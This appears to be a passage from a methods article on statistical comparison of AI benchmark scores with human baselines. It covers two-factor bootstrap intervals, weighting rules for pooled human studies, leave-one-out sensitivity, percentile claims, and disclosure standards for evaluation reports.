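V₁ is the variance of the AI system's success rate across questions, V₂ is the same for people, and r is the correlation between the two success rates. In the example, V₁ is 0.070. Suppose people's success rates have an SD of 20 points across questions, so V₂ is 0.04. If r is 0.8, the choice of questions contributes an SE of 2.2 points to the estimated lead, and the 95% interval becomes −1.4 to 9.9. If r is 0.2, the contribution is 4.2 points, and the interval is −4.7 to 13.2. Both intervals include zero, so a 50-question test can't establish that the system beats these four groups on similar questions in general.

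The lower correlation may be more accurate for some tests. On GPQA Diamond, NIST found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models. The labels might poorly reflect how hard the questions are for people, but the result is a reason not to assume that pairing helps as much when comparing people with models as it does when comparing two models.

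A recent study of pictures used a full version of this bootstrap. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, asked people how natural various images looked and compared their ratings with signals from 25 image and video generators. In one task, 143 people rated photographs of 140 faces, some with the eyes and mouth flipped. Each of the 10,000 replicates redrew participants and faces independently. Three details apply equally to an ordinary test:

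- The computer redrew participants within the groups that had seen the same pictures, so each group kept its original size.
- It kept the upright and upside-down versions of a face together. Likewise, several questions about one text should stay together.
- It used the same draws for every generator, so that differences between generators didn't reflect different samples of people or faces.

Leaving out one of the two factors can change a conclusion. In *LitArc-Bench*, Su, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 81 adults rate their feelings while reading 39 literary excerpts, and tested whether three language models predicted changes in those feelings better than a simple formula based on emotional words and position in the text. When they resampled only the excerpts, the intervals for the models' advantage excluded zero for both pleasantness and emotional intensity. When they also allowed for the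 choice of readers, the advantage for pleasantness remained, but all three intervals for intensity included zero.

This kind of joint resampling isn't possible when a study reports only summary results. The computer can recalculate the means of Studies A and B for a new draw of questions if their records include each answer, but it can't recalculate Study C's mean of 81 without question-level results. Holding that mean fixed while the AI score changes would break the pairing for Study C. The researcher can keep the questions fixed for everyone and limit the claim to this test, or run the two-factor bootstrap on A and B alone as a separate analysis. That separate analysis would assess the AI system's 8-point lead over those two studies, not its lead over the combined reference.

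Even individual records aren't always enough. To protect privacy, Su and colleagues gave each reader a new code for every excerpt in the public data. Outsiders can't tell which ratings came from the same person, so they can't repeat the joint analysis.

### The verdict on a score of 76

The verdict depends on the human reference and on whether its interval allows for differences between studies, even when the questions are held fixed. To include those differences, the computer draws the human average as 71.75 + 3.97 × t, where 3.97 is the standard error calculated from the spread of the four study means and t is drawn at random from the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom.

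| Human reference | Human variation included | AI lead | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-study average (71.75) | participants | 4.25 | 0.7 to 7.8 | above the average of these four studies |
| Equal-study average (71.75) | participants and studies | 4.25 | −8.6 to 17.1 | unclear for studies of this kind |
| Sample-weighted average (64.4) | participants | 11.6 | 8.3 to 14.8 | well above the average for these 495 people |
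| Precision-weighted average (66.1) | participants | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.1 | well above an average dominated by Study A |

The second row is the right one for a general statement about how the system compares with people on this test. Its interval includes both a lead of 17 points and a deficit of more than 8, so it doesn't show that the system and people are equally good. Testing the system more would barely narrow the interval, because even an exact AI score would reduce the half-width only from 12.9 to 12.6 points. With the same SEs, the system would have needed to score about 85 for the interval to exclude zero.

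The lead of 11.6 points is less secure than it looks because it depends mostly on Study A. Using the sample-weighted average to estimate the result of similar studies in general, with a between-study SD of 7.7, would give an interval for the lead of about −1 to 24 points. Even that interval is too narrow, because it doesn't account for uncertainty in the SD.

The separate comparisons explain the disagreement. The system scores 14 points above the people in Study A, 2 above those in Study B, 5 below those in Study C and 6 above those in Study D. Only the lead over Study A is clearly different from zero. The interval for the Study C difference is −9.9 to −0.1 with normal draws, but it would just include zero with t draws.

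Leaving out one study at a time reveals how much the result depends on each:

| Study left out | Equal-study average | AI lead | 95% interval (participants only) | Lead over the sample-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.75 | 4.25 | 0.7 to 7.8 | 11.6 |
| A | 75.0 | 1.0 | −3.0 to 5.0 | 1.4 |
| B | 71.0 | 5.0 | 1.2 to 8.8 | 12.4 |
| C | 68.7 | 7.3 | 3.6 to 11.1 | 12.5 |
| D | 72.3 | 3.7 | 0.2 to 7.2 | 11.9 |

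Without Study A, the system's lead almost disappears under either weighting rule. Study A may be the best of the four, so this doesn't justify dropping it, but readers should know that a claim that the system beats people here depends largely on one team's participants. If the interval also allows for differences between studies, it includes zero whichever study the researcher removes.

### CogBattery: 54 models and 13 tasks

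*CogBattery* is a much larger real comparison, based mostly on individual human records. It covers 54 openly available language models from 23 families. For each of the 13 psychological tasks, Hou and colleagues compared the models' unweighted average to the human mean from the task's source study.

In the 2-back memory test, the test-taker sees a series of letters and says whether each matches the letter two places earlier. On ordinary non-matching letters, people wrongly reported a match (a false alarm) 7.1% of the time and the models 32.8%, a difference of 25.7 percentage points (95% interval 15.9 to 34.1).

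That interval reflects the choice of model families but treats the human rate as exact. Resampling related models together prevents 10 versions of one model from counting as 10 independent results. The interval also leaves out variation from the choice of letter sequences and variation between runs, since each model gave one response per step with its randomness setting at zero.

Leaving out the human uncertainty can't change the conclusion for this result. If the human data came from 40 people, the standard error of a mean of 7.1% could be at most about 4 points, from the limit √(p(1 − p)/n). Including it would widen the interval to roughly 0.13 to 0.37. The excess also stayed between 0.226 and 0.269 when the team removed any one family.

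Across the benchmark, Hou and colleagues found that 104 intervals excluded zero when human means were held fixed, and 95 still did after they added human sampling error. The nine that no longer did included a headline result on remembering who said what. Holding the human mean fixed made little difference to most findings, but readers needed the second calculation to know which ones it affected.

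An interval of this kind doesn't account for differences between the human and AI tests. No human participants took the text versions, in which earlier letters stay visible and there is no time limit. Those changes should make the 2-back task easier, so they are unlikely to explain the models' false alarms, but part of the gap could still come from the format. The average is also a poor guide to any particular model, since 15 of the 54 had no excess.

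Relying on a published summary can limit the comparison, as it did for the betting task. Thirty-seven of the 54 models always placed the same bet, whether or not they were likely to be right. The human study's summary doesn't include how many people did the same, so Hou and colleagues couldn't say whether this was unusual.

### Beating the mean and beating most people

A system can beat the human mean without beating most people. If nine people score 80 and one scores 20, the mean is 74. A system that scores 76 is above the mean but beats only one of the ten people.

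To calculate the share of people a system beats, a researcher needs individual scores, or at least an SD and an assumed shape for the distribution. Bell curves with the means and SDs of Studies A to D put 81%, 57%, 31% and 64% of participants below 76. These percentages average 58%, or about 75% when weighted by number of participants. For Studies A and B, the researcher should count the people who scored below 76. With the four studies weighted equally, the system would need a score of about 90 to beat 90% of people.

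The SE of the human reference can't be used to answer this question. The system's lead is about four times that SE, so someone who mistook the SE for the spread between people would conclude that the system beats more than 99.9% of them.

In *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics* (2025), AI averaged 71.1 out of 100 across a first-year curriculum, and 128 students averaged 69.1. The estimated SDs were 1.5 for AI and 15.1 for the students. If the students' marks follow a bell curve, 71.1 would be higher than about 55% of them, and many students would have scored far above it.

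An AI's lead over people can also shrink toward the top of the distribution. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) compared the language model GPT-4o with people on tests of recognizing emotions from photographs of eyes. The model's average lead was about 20 percentage points, but at the 97th percentile on one test its lead was only 5 points.

Some percentile claims come from individual records. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), GPT-4.5 predicted how appropriate people would find various behaviors, and its answers were closer to the group's average than those of any of the 555 participants. When the model had to use whole numbers, as the participants did, it still beat 553 of them. This is strong evidence that the model predicts average opinion well, but weaker evidence that it has better social judgment, because a participant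 who sincerely disagrees with the majority counts as inaccurate.

Su and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol followed readers' average feelings more closely than a typical reader did on 69% to 82% of the excerpts, depending on the feeling measured. They reject the conclusion that the model reads better than people, because individual readers' responses naturally differ from the group mean.

A human baseline labelled "median" can also be above the median of everyone tested. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes testing 10 people on each game, leaving out those who don't finish a level, and ranking the rest by how few moves they need. If four or five finish, the baseline is the third-best person, who is near the middle of the finishers but did better than seven of the ten people tested. Scales based on shares of the world's population, like those of Romero and colleagues, would show such differences.

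### What a report should disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, is a good starting point even for harmless tests. It sets a minimum for each requirement and asks for more detail for full credit. A developer must at least state how many people formed the human baseline and what their qualifications were, and must also describe how they were recruited to get full credit. The developer must also report the time limit and permitted resources as a minimum, and add the incentives and the time people actually spent for full credit.

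The standard requires these details in the developer's own report even if someone else tested the people. For a reference built from four studies, that means four sets of details, and a citation to each paper isn't enough. A combined reference also needs several items that a single baseline doesn't:

| Subject | Disclosure under *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Addition for a combined reference |
|---|---|---|
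| AI score | summary statistic, uncertainty and number of runs | whether the uncertainty covers the choice of questions |
| People tested | number, qualifications and recruitment | a table with these details for every study, and any excluded studies |
| Human score | summary statistic, uncertainty and differences from the AI test | each study's mean, SE and weight, and how summary-only studies entered the interval |
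| Test conditions | time, resources and incentives | differences in conditions between the studies |
| Conclusion | evidence that would have changed it, and whether the developer registered this in advance | the target quantity, the AI lead with its interval, and leave-one-out results |

The report should state the target quantity in a full sentence, for example as "the average result of these four studies" or "the average result of similar studies". Otherwise, readers can't tell which of the intervals for the same 4.25-point lead applies. The report should also say specifically how Studies C and D were treated, for example "normal draws using the published SEs". *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for AI evaluation reports, also covers which sources of uncertainty the evaluators left out and why.

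A developer who registers the weighting rule and the main comparison before scoring the AI can show that the score didn't influence either choice. If the human studies are already public, the developer can also calculate and publish the whole human reference beforehand.

An interval for each score does not replace an interval for the difference between them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes sample text in which a hypothetical AI model scores 47.3% (interval 42.1% to 52.5%) and hypothetical experts score 62% (interval 51.7% to 72.3%). These intervals overlap, but if the errors are independent, the experts' 14.7-point lead has an interval of about 3 to 26 points, which excludes zero.
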